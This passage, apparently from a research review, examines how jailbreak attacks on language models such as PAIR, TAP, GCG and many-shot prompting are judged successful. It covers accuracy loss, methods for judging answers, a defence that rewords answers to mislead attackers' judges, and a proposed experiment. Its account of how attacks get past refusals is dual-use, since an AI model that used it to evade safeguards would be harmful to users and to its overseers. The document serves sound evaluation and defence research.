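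PAIR had the highest tax. The loss on maths was up to 92% according to the abstract, and 91% on the school problems according to the discussion of the 70B model under the standing instruction. The original model solved 93.9% of those problems, so a tax of 91% means that only about 8% of the answers PAIR obtained were correct. The counter-instruction did not reduce accuracy, and many-shot prompting and the further training reduced it only slightly. These models could therefore still solve the problems, and something about PAIR's prompts stopped them.

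How often an attack got past refusals had little to do with how accurate the resulting answers were. GCG and TAP succeeded about equally often on the school problems but reduced accuracy by very different amounts. On Claude 3.5 Haiku, PAIR and TAP got answers more than 99% of the time, while accuracy fell by up to 26% for the attacks tested. The loss of accuracy did not consistently shrink with model size or grow with problem difficulty, although PAIR still reduced the 70B model's accuracy by more than 80% on the hardest competition problems.

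In one example, the model had to work out how many more kilograms of cargo one worker earned than another. It correctly answered 20 for the harmless version. After a many-shot attack on the criminal version, it wrote detailed reasoning, made a mistake in an intermediate step and answered 7. A judge that checked only for a detailed answer on the right topic would have accepted this response.

The tax compares *U*, which covers only the questions the model answered, with *U*₀, which covers all of them. If an attack gets past the refusal mainly on easy questions, the tax will look too low. This could matter for many-shot prompting, which succeeded on fewer than 20% of the biology questions in one test.

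The experiment compares whole attacks, so it does not isolate the effect of the choice of target. Six of the eight attacks have no target text, and the other two, GCG and AutoDAN, differ in their search methods and in the prompts they produce. PAIR and TAP rewrite the text around the question, which can confuse the model or change the problem. Nikolić and colleagues told the rewriting model not to change the question itself, but an unchanged question can still be hard to answer in a long fictional scenario. The differences in accuracy show that an attack can make answers less accurate even when the model no longer refuses, but they do not show how much accuracy a different target would have preserved.

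### Three ways to check an answer without an answer key

Harmful requests still need some other check. Three proposals from 2026 each give the judge something more to compare the answer with.

#### Anchored references

*How Real is Your Jailbreak?* (Liu, Li and colleagues, January 2026) proposed comparing each answer with an *anchored reference*, a list of the keywords and points a full answer should contain. A model would often refuse to write the points for a harmful request, so the method breaks the request into less harmful parts and combines the results.

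The judge then sorts the answer into one of five classes: rejective, irrelevant, unhelpful, incorrect or successful. If the request is for the library's opening hours, "It opens in the morning" would be unhelpful and "It opens at three in the morning" would be incorrect.

Liu and colleagues tested the method on 200 requests, with five attacks on each of four models. Five graduate students also judged the answers, and the majority decided. Averaged over the 20 combinations of attack and model, the success rates were as follows:

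| Judge | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| People | 11.1% |
| Anchored references | 9.7% |
| The same method without references | 18.5% |
| StrongREJECT | 21.1% |
| HarmBench classifier | 35.9% |
| GPT-4 with a harmfulness scale | 38.6% |

In a typical combination, the method's success rate differed from the students' by 1.6 percentage points. The references helped, since the success rate nearly doubled without them.

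But these are overall rates, and two judges can report the same rate while accepting different answers. If the students accept 22 of 200 answers and the method accepts 22 others, both report 11% but they agree on no successes. Nothing suggests that this happened here, but only an answer-by-answer comparison could rule out partial disagreement. The method also depends on its references, which GPT-3.5 helped to write. It could reject a correct answer that takes an approach the reference doesn't mention.

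#### Checking the steps

SEAV, which Wu and colleagues proposed in September, checks whether the answer would work. It splits the answer into steps, searches the web for evidence on each one, identifies which steps depend on others, and checks that they are in a workable order. A language model then scores the whole answer from 0 to 1, and a score above 0.25 counts as a success.

SEAV reached an F1 score of 91.2% on 262 answers that people had labelled as successes or failures. F1 is high only when most of the answers a judge accepts are true successes and the judge accepts most of the true successes. StrongREJECT, which needs much less computation, scored 91.7% on the same answers, so SEAV's extra checking did not improve F1.

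SEAV did better on 154 answers in which a model gave deliberately wrong information instead of refusing. StrongREJECT accepted 95.5% of them and a plain judge model 57.8%, but even SEAV accepted 42.2%. Some of these answers may be correct by accident, since Wu and colleagues did not check each one. SEAV's result also depends on the model that runs it. With GLM-5 instead of Gemini 3 Flash, it accepted 18.2%, which is hard to reconcile with the abstract's description of the results as stable across evaluator models.

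Wu and colleagues rearranged the steps in 137 harmless how-to guides. When the new order could no longer work, SEAV withdrew its acceptance 61% of the time, and StrongREJECT 1.5% of the time. When the new order was still valid, SEAV changed its verdict in 9.6% of cases. A plain judge with web search detected 82% of the impossible orders and wrongly changed its verdict on 13% of the valid ones. It was arguably as good as SEAV, although it had accepted fewer than half of the original guides.

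SEAV also rejected many answers that earlier benchmarks had labelled as successes: 51% of the sample from JailbreakBench, 35% from WildGuardMix and 22% from GPTFuzz, but none from JailbreakQR. Each sample contained only 49 to 77 answers. No independent judge decided which labels were correct, so these figures show only how often SEAV disagreed with the old labels, and SEAV may be wrong in some of those cases.

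Most of the rejected answers failed because of wrong facts or faulty procedures. Liu and colleagues classed few failures as incorrect and many as unhelpful. Part of the difference is probably that their method tests helpfulness first, so an answer that is both vague and wrong counts as unhelpful. Wu and colleagues started with answers that had already passed as successes, which removes many of the vague ones.

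#### Reconstructing the request

*Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (Davis, Emil-Popescu and Jana, October 2026) reverses the judge's task by having a language model read only the answer and write the request it would satisfy. This reconstruction leaves out anything the answer merely repeats or refuses. The method then creates five decoys, which are requests that resemble the original but ask for something different. In each of five comparisons, a model chooses the reconstruction, a decoy or neither as the match for the original request. The attack counts as a success if the model chooses the reconstruction at least three times.

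This works well on refusals. Across three small judge models, the average error on three kinds of refusal was at most 0.012 on a scale from 0 to 1. It works much worse on real successes, with an average error of 0.43 for substantive answers and 0.52 for incomplete ones that still counted as fulfilling the request. Many of these answers did not contain enough to reveal what the user had asked.

Davis and colleagues derive how far this can distort the success rate. Let *r* be the share of answers from which the request can be reconstructed, after a correction for mistakes in the comparisons. Let *α* be the largest share of true successes that hide the request, and *β* the largest share of failures that reveal it. The true success rate *φ* then satisfies

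$$\frac{r - \beta}{1 - \beta} \le \varphi \le \frac{r}{1 - \alpha}$$

The measured value of *α* is about 0.40 for substantive answers, and that of *β* is about 0.06 for incoherent answers, the kind of failure with the highest *β*. If *r* is 0.42, the true success rate could be from 38% to 70%. The method is cautious by design, but a developer who used it to show that a model is safe could miss a large share of the successful attacks.

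Reconstruction agreed moderately with human labels. Depending on the judge model, its F1 ranged from 61% to 69% on StrongREJECT answers and from 54% to 79% on HarmBench answers. A plain yes-or-no judge ranged from 7% to 58% on StrongREJECT and from 3% to 65% on HarmBench. Checking whether the answer began with a refusal phrase scored 74% on HarmBench, better than reconstruction with the weakest judge model.

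Across judge models, the reported success of I-GCG ranged from 6% to 88% with the plain judge and from 36% to 48% with reconstruction. The judge model also guided the attack, so each figure comes from a separate run with different answers, and some of the 82-point difference may reflect how well the attack worked.

#### Comparing the three

The agreement figures from different studies can't be ranked against each other. StrongREJECT's F1 was 91.7% when Wu and colleagues ran it with Gemini 3 Flash as the judge, but between 21% and 35% when Davis and colleagues ran it on different answers with three judge models of 8 to 12 billion parameters. The judge model and the choice of answers evidently affect agreement more than the differences between good methods do.

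| Method | Compares the answer with | Agreement with people | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchored references | points a full answer should contain | success rates within 1.6 points on average | the reference may be wrong or incomplete |
| SEAV | web evidence on each step | F1 of 91.2% | accepted 42% of deliberately wrong answers |
| Reconstruction | the request that the answer would satisfy | F1 of 54% to 79% | misses many true successes |

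Each method's definition of success may also not match the intended meaning. Suppose the library is open on Monday and a tester wants to know whether an attack can make the model say that it is closed. SEAV would find evidence that the library is open and reject the answer the attack was meant to produce. Reconstruction would turn both "It is closed" and "It opens at nine" into a question about Monday's hours, and accept either. An anchored reference could contain the false statement, but the check for factual errors might still reject it.

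When an attack aims at a particular statement, a better test is whether that statement and the relevant part of the answer entail each other. The 2026 methods suit requests for instructions, where the attacker wants any instructions that work. Even for these requests, Wu and colleagues note that a developer may regard a wrong answer as a failure of the model because it should have refused.

### How much wording alone can move a judge

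Judges often give two answers different scores even when they mean the same thing. *D-Judge* (Gong, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses this flaw as a defence. Many attacks work over several turns and use a judge's scores to decide what to try next. D-Judge rewords each of the model's answers before the attacker sees it, so that the attacker's judge gives a misleading score. An entailment classifier checks that the original and reworded answers follow from each other. If they don't, the system tries again, up to five times.

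The table shows how often a rewording passed the entailment check and scored higher for harmfulness than the original. It leaves out answers that already had the highest possible score.

| Judge model | 4-point scale | 5-point scale | 10-point scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 54.1% | 67.9% | 70.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 45.4% | 62.7% | 64.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 46.3% | 63.6% | 62.1% |

Specialised judges were no harder to influence. Two versions of StrongREJECT gave higher scores 56% and 59% of the time. These percentages measure how often scores rose, not by how much, so a rise from 3 to 4 counts the same as a rise from 3 to 10. A finer scale also registers smaller changes, which may explain part of the difference between the columns. Some scores would rise even if the judge read the same answer twice, so a full test would also need to measure how often that happens.

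The rewordings also probably didn't always keep the original meaning. The rewriting model's instructions are to keep every fact but remove warnings and words such as "might", and to support the user's aim openly. "The library might be closed on Monday" doesn't entail "The library is closed on Monday". If such a rewording passed the check, the entailment classifier was wrong, and the higher score may have been correct. The results are therefore evidence of a problem with the judges, the entailment check or both. Gong and colleagues also had people assess whether rewordings in the training data kept the meaning, which is the right way to separate these explanations. If people assessed the rewordings that raised scores in the same way, the results would show how many of the increases were mistakes by the judge.

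The defence still cut the average success rate of five attacks on GPT-4o from 58.3% to 8.6%, measured on the original answers rather than the reworded ones. Attackers evidently rely heavily on scores that a change of tone can shift.

Attacks that choose targets by a judge's score have the same weakness. The dynamic attack, for example, may select an answer only because it sounds more confident, and because the attack's scoring is circular, that confidence would count as success again.

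### An experiment that would measure the trade-off

To find out how much ease a reworded target buys and how much meaning it costs, an experimenter should change only the target. The model, the requests, the search method, the number of search steps and the length of the suffix should all stay the same. The experiment could run as follows:

1. Choose questions with known answers and train a model to refuse them, as Nikolić and colleagues did.
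2. For each question, write down the intended answer and collect several targets: close paraphrases, shorter versions, openings and a few sentences that deliberately change the meaning.
3. Have people rate how well each complete target keeps the intended meaning, without knowing its loss or how the attack turned out. They should see the question and use the wording that Morris and colleagues recommend.
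4. Run the same search several times on every target.
5. Record whether the model produced the target and, separately, whether its complete answer conveyed the intended meaning. People or an answer key should decide this, and no judge should have helped to choose the targets.

If *T* means that the model produced the target and *M* that its answer conveyed the intended meaning, then

$$P(M) = P(T)\,P(M \mid T) + P(\text{not } T)\,P(M \mid \text{not } T)$$

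*P*(*T*) measures how easy the attack is, and *P*(*M* | *T*) measures how often the answer has the intended meaning when the search succeeds in producing the target. The last term covers cases in which the model gives the right answer in different words from the target.

Invented results for the library might look like this, with fidelity on the scale from 1 to 5:

| Target | Rated fidelity | Model produced the target | Answer said the library is closed |
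|---|---|---|---|
| The library is closed on Monday | 5.0 | 40% | 42% |
| The library isn't open on Monday | 4.9 | 65% | 63% |
| The library has shorter hours on Monday | 1.5 | 95% | 4% |
| On Monday, the library | not rated | 98% | 50% |

The experimenter would plot each complete target as a point, with rated fidelity on the horizontal axis and the rate at which the model produced that target on the vertical axis. "The library isn't open on Monday" would lie well above "The library is closed on Monday" at almost the same fidelity, so rewording would have made the attack easier with almost no loss of meaning. "The library has shorter hours on Monday" would lie higher still, but its fidelity would be much lower. A second plot, with the last column on the vertical axis, would show how much of the apparent gain remains in the answers. Openings are too short to rate usefully, so the experimenter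 would compare them only on the last column.

Detecting a small difference between targets would take many runs. With 50 requests and four runs each, as in *AdvPrefix*, the difference between two success rates near 50% has a margin of error of about 10 points either way, even if the runs are independent. Using the same requests for every target should help, because the experimenter can compare the targets request by request. The targets should also have similar lengths, or the experiment will partly measure the effect of length.

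Existing studies have done most of the parts separately:

| Part of the design | Closest existing work | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Change only the target | *AdvPrefix*; Ben-Tov and Sharif | several wordings with rated fidelity |
| Score with a judge that didn't choose the targets | Ben-Tov and Sharif; the rescored results in *AdvPrefix* | human labels for answers to the new targets |
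| Set the standard of meaning by human ratings | Morris and colleagues | the same for targets, since they reworded inputs |
| Use questions with known answers | Nikolić and colleagues | a comparison of targets within one attack |

None of these studies rates several wordings of one intended meaning and then attacks each with the same search. *AdvPrefix* comes closest among those that look at the target, but its 800 hand-labelled answers all came from attacks with the standard opening.

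A smaller experiment could reuse the benchmark released by Nikolić and colleagues, who already ran GCG on two of their models. Repeating those runs with openings selected by the *AdvPrefix* method, and marking the answers against the benchmark's answer key, would show whether a better opening yields more correct answers or only fewer refusals.
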